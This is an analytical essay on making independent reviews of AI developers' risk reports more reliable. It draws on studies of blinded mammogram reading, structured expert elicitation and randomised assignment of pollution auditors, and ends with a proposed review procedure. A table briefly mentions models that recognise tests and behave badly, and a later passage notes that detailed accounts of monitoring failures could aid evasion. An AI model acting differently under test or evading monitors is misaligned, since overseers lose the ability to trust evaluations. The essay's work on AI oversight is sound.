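In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared about 740,000 women whose second reader could see the first reader's decision with about 380,000 whose second reader was blinded, meaning the software hid that decision.

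| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, if the first did | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls, if the first did not | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled in the end | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| All women screened in whom readers found cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |

The top two rows are estimates for women attending their first screening. They suggest that a second reader who could see a recall decision sometimes deferred to it, so nobody asked for a third opinion. Blinding seems to have spared some healthy women further tests, but it did not clearly help readers find more cancers.

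This was not a randomised trial, and 37 of the 43 screening centres used almost entirely one method or the other. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded. Because first readers decide before second readers, they could not have been copying them, so differences between the centres probably explain part of the result. The six centres that used both methods had similar results, so those differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

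For AI risk reviews, the second row of the table matters most. Seeing that a colleague had found nothing wrong made no difference to the second reader, perhaps because readers find nothing wrong in about 95% of cases and so learn little from it. Reviewers who expect a developer to rate the risk "low" may also pay little attention when it does. If so, hiding the rating would not help them catch many more dangers. The skin specialists, however, did follow less severe diagnoses.

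Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which the programme recalled every woman the readers disagreed about. Blinding raised the share of cancers caught from 76% to 83%, but it also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. In both countries, the effect of blinding depended on how the programme handled disagreements. If any "high" verdict on an AI model led to further testing, blinding reviewers might catch more dangerous models and delay more safe ones. An arbitrator could prevent some of those delays, but might also overrule a reviewer who was right.

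A second reader adds less than the first, even when blinded to the first reader's decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but only about one in seven of the additional women recalled had cancer, compared with about one in five of those recalled by the first readers.

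### Estimating twice

Blinding can end once everyone has recorded a judgment. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, see limited feedback on what the others said, and revise their answers over several rounds. Hanea and Hemming, in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, list consensus among its aims. IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a variant that lets experts talk more freely but does not ask them to agree:

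1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately records a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names.
3. The experts discuss their evidence and reasons, and check that they all understood the question in the same way.
4. Each expert privately records a second set of estimates.
5. The facilitator combines these mathematically, for example by averaging them.

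*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested IDEA on 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Working in groups of five, they judged how likely other researchers were to replicate each of 25 published findings. Replication studies had already tested these findings, but the participants did not see the results.

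After discussion, 254 of the 625 best estimates moved closer to the right answer, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. The average probability was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings. But everyone took part in a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each finding twice. Wintle and colleagues mention an earlier survey, with no structured discussion, that was right about 18 of 21 findings. That survey covered different findings, but its result is a reason not to credit IDEA with all of the groups' success.

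Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the number of stranded turtles. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat individuals' estimates, which simple averaging could also have achieved. But the second round improved both the individual and the group estimates. Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that IDEA also did well against a simple average and a prediction market in forecasting geopolitical events.

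Talking makes estimates less independent. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that in geopolitical forecasts this loss was fairly small and better group accuracy made up for it. AI risk reviewers could keep their first-round estimates as a record of how far they agreed before talking, then use a second round after discussion to improve them. Giving ranges would also show whether they mean the same thing by "very low".

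### Who chooses and pays the auditor

None of these methods changes a reviewer's reasons to please the company under review. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories have to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with these audits. Before the experiment, factories chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about $480 per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

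The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
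- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more, from about $700 to $1,050 per audit.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the usual system. The table combines the results for eight pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85% | 67% |
| Backchecks | 56% | 62% |
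| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also raised the pollution levels that auditors reported by 0.10 standard deviations. Relative to the backchecks, the increase was 0.21 standard deviations, enough to remove about 70% of the under-reporting. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in better auditors.

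Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the usual system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, so they had the most to fear from honest reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system also widened the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

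Every plant in the reformed system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. There is some evidence about individual changes, though. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when bonuses for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Recently backchecked audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system, perhaps because they realised that backchecks could happen there too.

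Some parts of the reform might not work alone. A central fund would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody checked their readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warned that its effects might fade over time, for instance if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

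An AI version would have a regulator or an independent fund assign reviewers to companies. The gain would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, where many auditors were inventing results, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports. There are also few qualified reviewers, and they need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder still, because a second visit can't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

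### Checking the developer's facts

The Gujarat experiment also shows what separate evidence can add. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. The backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The audits alone might have raised suspicion, because 73% of the reported readings were just below the limit. But plants that cleaned up only as much as the law required could have produced a similar pattern, so someone had to measure the air separately to find out whether the reports were accurate.

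A reviewer of a risk report can get separate evidence by running tests, examining raw records, or interviewing staff who have not seen the company's answers to the reviewer's questions. Each can expose different errors:

| Evidence | What it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own tests | A test that the developer ran or scored badly | Bad behaviour by a model that recognises tests |
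| Raw records | Convenient exclusions and mistakes in analysis | Events that the company never recorded |
| Interviews | Doubts that never reached the report | A false belief that all the staff share |

Tests require access to the model and the skill to bring out its abilities. Raw records contain company secrets and take time to read. Interviews take less work but depend on employees coming forward, and METR conducted only one for its 2025 review.

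Random backchecks could reduce the work. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who repeats 20 results at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If only two results are wrong, the chance falls to 19%, so a reviewer should repeat the few results that matter most and choose the rest at random. The developer should not know in advance which results the reviewer will repeat.

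### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Most people can see the evidence reviewers collect only if the reviewers publish it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She says outside investigators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for new ways to test them.

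She argues that publication would let companies learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. It would also bring in scientists from other backgrounds, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from faster progress. And it would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the investigation was any good, and a company can more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

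Cotra accepts that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. That would help readers catch misinterpretations more than false measurements.

There are good reasons to withhold some evidence. The redactions that METR accepted in Anthropic's 2025 report covered how the company filters its training data and trains its models, details that competitors could use. A full account of how a monitoring system fails could also help someone evade it, and tests become less useful if information about them ends up in later models' training data.

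Cotra acknowledges that redactions and limited staff time make complete transparency impossible. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but not its code or prompts. She considers private sharing between companies a possible alternative for some purposes, but says people have tried it and found it very difficult. Private sharing would also leave out the independent scientists.

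Part of the benefit is available without full publication. METR already tells readers when a finding depends on redacted evidence. A second evaluator could also examine the confidential evidence under the same restrictions as the first, though this would give more people access to sensitive information. An evaluator from a different field would be especially useful.

### A procedure for AI risk reviews

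These designs could be combined. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends a similar approach, based on IDEA, for scientific journals. For an AI risk report, it might work like this:

1. The developer and the reviewers list the premises that more than one of them takes from the same source.
2. One reviewer checks the most important premise using separate evidence.
3. Every reviewer studies the evidence without the developer's risk rating, then records a verdict as a range and a best estimate, with reasons. Nobody sees another reviewer's draft before then.
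4. The reviewers exchange drafts, discuss their disagreements and record second verdicts.
5. They publish their first and final verdicts, along with the developer's replies.

Reviewers could choose which premise to check by multiplying the chance that each premise is false by how much the estimated risk would rise if it were. Suppose the estimated risk is 2%. One premise has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is, the risk is 4%. Another has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is, the risk is 20%. The first premise adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected risk and the second adds 0.9, so the reviewers should check the second, even though it is more likely to be true.

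METR's 2025 checklist and its two published reviews of the Opus 4.6 report already cover parts of this. In 2025 METR also recommended that Anthropic specify which evidence, if wrong, would change the report's conclusion. The largest change would be to the order of events, because METR saw the internal team's drafts before finishing its own reviews.

Hiding the risk rating from reviewers would be difficult. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low" in both reports that METR reviewed, so a reviewer could guess the rating of the next one. The developer would have to separate its evidence from its conclusions, and its choice of evidence might still reveal the rating. Reviewers who comment on early drafts would know too much to give a blinded verdict, so the developer would need different people for the two jobs. Having reviewers reach their first verdicts separately would also delay the conversations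 in which they correct one another's misunderstandings.

### The worked example with fewer repeated misses

In the earlier worked example, the second reviewer repeated 80% of the first reviewer's misses, and a model with two "low" verdicts had a 2.8% chance of being dangerous. If the new procedure cut the share of repeated misses to 50%, that chance would fall to 1.8%. This drop is about 60% of the one that fully independent reviewers would bring.

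But reviewers who work separately might also disagree more often about safe models, as happened in the Dutch screening programme. The last column shows the results if the second reviewer gives a "high" rating to 10%, instead of 3%, of the safe models that the first reviewer passed.

| After a first "low" verdict | 80% repeated | 50% repeated | 50% repeated, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that both pass | 2,400 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
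| Dangerous models that the second catches | 600 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Safe models that the second calls "high" | 2,565 | 2,565 | 8,550 |
| Chance of danger after two "low" verdicts | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Chance of danger after "low" then "high" | 19% | 37% | 15% |

The extra false alarms barely affect the meaning of two "low" verdicts. But they more than double the number of disagreements to resolve, from about 4,100 to 10,000, and make each one less likely to reveal a real danger. A developer that adopted this procedure would need to plan for more follow-up testing.

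The figure of 50% is only an illustration, because the trials of blinding and auditor assignment come from other fields. The actual drop in repeated misses would depend on what causes them. Recording verdicts early can prevent only misses caused by seeing someone else's conclusion, and checking a premise can prevent only misses caused by that premise. If most repeated misses come from shared training, or from a false premise that nobody thought to list, the rate could stay close to 80%.
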